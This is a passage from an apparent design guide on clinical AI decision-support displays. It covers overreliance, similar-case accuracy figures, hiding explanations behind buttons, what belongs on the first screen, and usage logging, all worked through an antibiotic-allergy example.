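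Asking doctors for a first answer can also lead them to ignore good advice. Swaroop and colleagues note that experts may pay less attention to advice after working out their own answer. If this happens, the tool's records would show doctors almost never changing their first answer, even when the tool was right. If doctors enter their first answers within a second or two, they are probably clicking anything to reach the advice.

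A compromise is to ask the doctor a question before showing a recommendation only when the question could expose an error. Answering first takes an extra 17 seconds, which adds up to 17 minutes for all 60 recommendations in a shift. If the antibiotic tool asked only about the six patients with a penicillin allergy on record, answering would take less than two minutes. The question does not have to be about the drug. For example, "Penicillin reaction: stomach upset, age 6. Have you asked the patient?" would direct the doctor to the doubtful fact before she saw the recommendation based on it. Talking to the patient would take longer than 17 seconds, but the question is meant to prompt that conversation.

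### Performance on similar past cases

Another way to save time is to replace some of the reasoning with a short statement of how well the tool did on patients like this one. A line such as "Right for 9 in 10 similar patients" takes a couple of seconds to read. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026) argues for this approach in clinical decision support, using a study with 272 participants. It reports that stating the AI's overall accuracy did not improve decisions but stating its performance on similar cases did, and that this information was especially valuable when the AI was "wrong but confident".

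The 272 participants were adults in the United States recruited online, not clinicians. The study is evidently the one that Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) describe in *Beyond Predictions*, since all four of them also worked on the later paper. Participants guessed whether each of 40 Californians earned more than $80,000 a year. The AI was wrong about eight of the Californians. For four of these, the confidence score and the accuracy on similar people were both below the AI's average, which was a reason to doubt its prediction. For the other four, both were misleadingly high.

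| What people saw | Correct guesses | Odds of following wrong advice, after a fair warning | Odds of following wrong advice, with a misleading figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 79.0% | 1 | 1 |
| Advice and confidence score | 82.5% | 0.61 | 2.79 |
| Advice and accuracy on similar people | 81.5% | 0.55 | 1.88 |

(The odds are relative to advice alone. People with no AI guessed 78.0% correctly.)

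Accuracy on similar people did no better overall than an ordinary confidence score. Compared with showing no figure, both helped people reject wrong advice when the figure was low, but made them more likely to follow wrong advice when it was high, so the later paper's claim is too strong. The increase was smaller with accuracy on similar people, but the difference was not significant.

The antibiotic tool could easily produce misleading figures. If its developers counted doxycycline as correct for every patient with a recorded penicillin allergy, the tool would have an excellent record on similar patients, including those who were not actually allergic. The designer can detect this failure by comparing how often doctors follow wrong advice with and without a high figure beside it. Until this has been tested, it is probably safest to show the figure only as a warning, when the tool has done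 clearly worse on similar patients than on average.

Some tools show similar cases, or what clinicians did in them. Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024), in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, showed 69 physicians four labelled X-rays of the diagnosis that the AI had suggested. When the AI was right, the physicians were correct 69% of the time, compared with 64% when they saw the diagnosis alone. When the AI was wrong, they were correct 27% of the time with or without the X-rays. Examples seemed less helpful in *Examining explainable clinical decision support systems with think aloud protocols*, where 7 of 10 participants said that the example patients shown beside a lung cancer relapse score confused or misled them. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), a study of sepsis treatment, displayed how often clinicians had chosen a treatment for similar patients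 and whether they had mostly agreed. This could help a doctor see that a choice is contested, but if her colleagues usually treat false allergies as real, the display will show their agreement without revealing the error.

### Detail on demand

The most common way to shorten a display is to put the explanation behind a button. *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (2025) recommends hiding complex explanations by default and letting clinicians open them, typically when they disagree with the AI. The reasoning is that when they agree, the advice is enough confirmation. Hiding explanations also seems to follow the FDA's advice on avoiding information overload, and it works well for material that few doctors need. For example, users of Oracle's health record open a tool's model card in a separate box from the notification, according to Oracle's *View a Decision Support Intervention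 Summary*, so they don't have to read about the training data again for each patient.

The argument fails for the minimum content because the doctor has no reason to press the button when a false allergy entry makes doxycycline look like an ordinary choice.

Doctors may also rarely click to open an explanation. *Effectiveness and usage of a decision support system to improve stroke prevention* reports a 2017 trial in which general practitioners saw a notification and could click it to read the information and advice. Over nine months the system displayed 3,848 notifications, and doctors opened 188 of them, or 5%. They accepted the advice 32 times. Use was highest in the first month and then declined. Overload from this system is unlikely to explain the low use, because each doctor saw an average of only one notification every two working days. The click in this trial opened the advice itself.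 If the advice were already visible, doctors might click to see an explanation more or less often, but designers should not assume that they will do so often.

The effect on safety is easy to estimate. In the invented example, doctors correct 20% of wrong advice when they see only the drug name and 45% when they see the minimum content. If the minimum sits behind a button that they press 5% of the time, they correct:

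0.05 × 45% + 0.95 × 20% = 21.25%

That is almost the same as showing the drug name alone. The layered version looks very efficient because it cuts the average time from 20 seconds to less than 6. A vendor could truthfully tell the hospital that it provides every required item, but it would meet the minimum only formally. Even 21.25% may be too high, since the doctors who press the button may be those who were already suspicious and would have caught the error anyway.

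Clinicians' stated preferences do not settle how much an alert should explain. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, 7 of 11 participants preferred a mock alert with a thorough explanation and a link to the evidence, and 2 preferred a brief message with a link. However, each pair of alerts differed in several ways at once, and participants judged them without a patient waiting. Requiring doctors to open the explanation before they can prescribe is not a solution either, because they can click without reading. One general practitioner in *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI* also warned that a tool with "constant clicks" would go unused.

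### What belongs on the first screen

The designer can decide what to hide by imagining a doctor who never presses a button and applying the omission test to what she sees. Every item the test requires belongs on the first screen, and the rest can go behind a button or into the documentation.

Applied to the 71-year-old woman's recommendation, the rule gives this arrangement:

| Item | Place | Reason |
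|---|---|---|
| Doxycycline, and why not amoxicillin | First screen | Without the reason, she may reject right advice |
| Recorded reaction, next to the allergy | First screen | It exposes a false allergy |
| Amoxicillin three weeks ago | First screen | She may not think to look for it |
| Cultures the tool could not see | First screen | She may assume that it saw them |
| Kidney function | First screen only if the drug or dose depends on it | Irrelevant to doxycycline here |
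| Success rate for similar patients | Behind a button, unless clearly below average | A high figure may mislead her |
| Attribution chart and guideline text | Behind a button | Useful for questions, seldom for catching errors |
| Training data and validation study | Documentation | The same for every patient |

The first screen could then read:

*Doxycycline, not amoxicillin*
*Penicillin allergy on record: stomach upset, age 6*
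*Amoxicillin prescribed 3 weeks ago, outcome not recorded*
*Cultures from other hospitals not available*

This is only a few words shorter than the original note, because the omission test had already removed most of the unnecessary content. Putting each fact on its own line, always in the same place, may save more time than cutting those few words. The designer can test the layout by showing doctors the screen for 15 seconds, taking it away, and asking whether anything on it made them doubt the recommendation. If most of them missed the recorded reaction, the layout has not solved the problem. Moving the reaction behind a button would only hide the problem, so the hospital should return to the other options, such as having the triage nurse ask about the allergy.

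A short, specific label can sometimes replace a longer item. "Allergy entry doubtful" gives the doctor a reason to press the button, while "More information" looks the same for every patient. The number of steps still matters for items that belong in a second layer. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) includes a measure designers can use for this, the minimum number of links, overviews or questions a user needs to reach the right answer.

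### Usage records that reveal failure

Once the tool is in use, the hospital needs to record what appeared on the screen for each recommendation and when, what the doctor opened, and what she prescribed and when. The researchers in the stroke prevention trial set a good example by logging how often doctors saw, hovered over, opened and answered each notification. They found that some doctors opened none of the notifications while others opened nearly all of them, so an average opening rate of 50% could mean that half of the doctors never see the second layer. Swaroop and colleagues could predict from the first half of a session who would overrely on the AI in the second half, so a few people may account for many of the errors.

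A low opening rate is harmless if the second layer contains only optional material. The hospital can check this by linking the log to what the pharmacist discovers the next morning. If doctors keep prescribing doxycycline to patients whose recorded allergies are false, and the fact that would have exposed the error was behind a button they didn't open, that fact belongs on the first screen.

Doctors may also skip a line on the first screen, and the log won't show whether they read it because reading it takes no click. Before launch, the hospital can use eye tracking to help check. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues used it in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* to study how 19 intensive care physicians responded to safe and unsafe recommendations. After launch, the hospital can compare how doctors respond to different recorded reactions. Doctors who read the line should question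 "stomach upset, age 6" much more often than "swelling of the throat, age 40". If they question both equally often, or prescribe within two seconds in both cases, they are probably not reading it.

Doctors may behave differently if they think the log will be used to judge them. Greengrass warns that clinicians may conceal doubts and provisional judgments if someone could later use a record of their reasoning to assess their competence. A doctor who feared being judged might open every explanation just to have it on record, and the opening rate would then be useless for evaluating the display. The hospital should decide before launch who can see individual doctors' records, and tell the doctors what it has decided.
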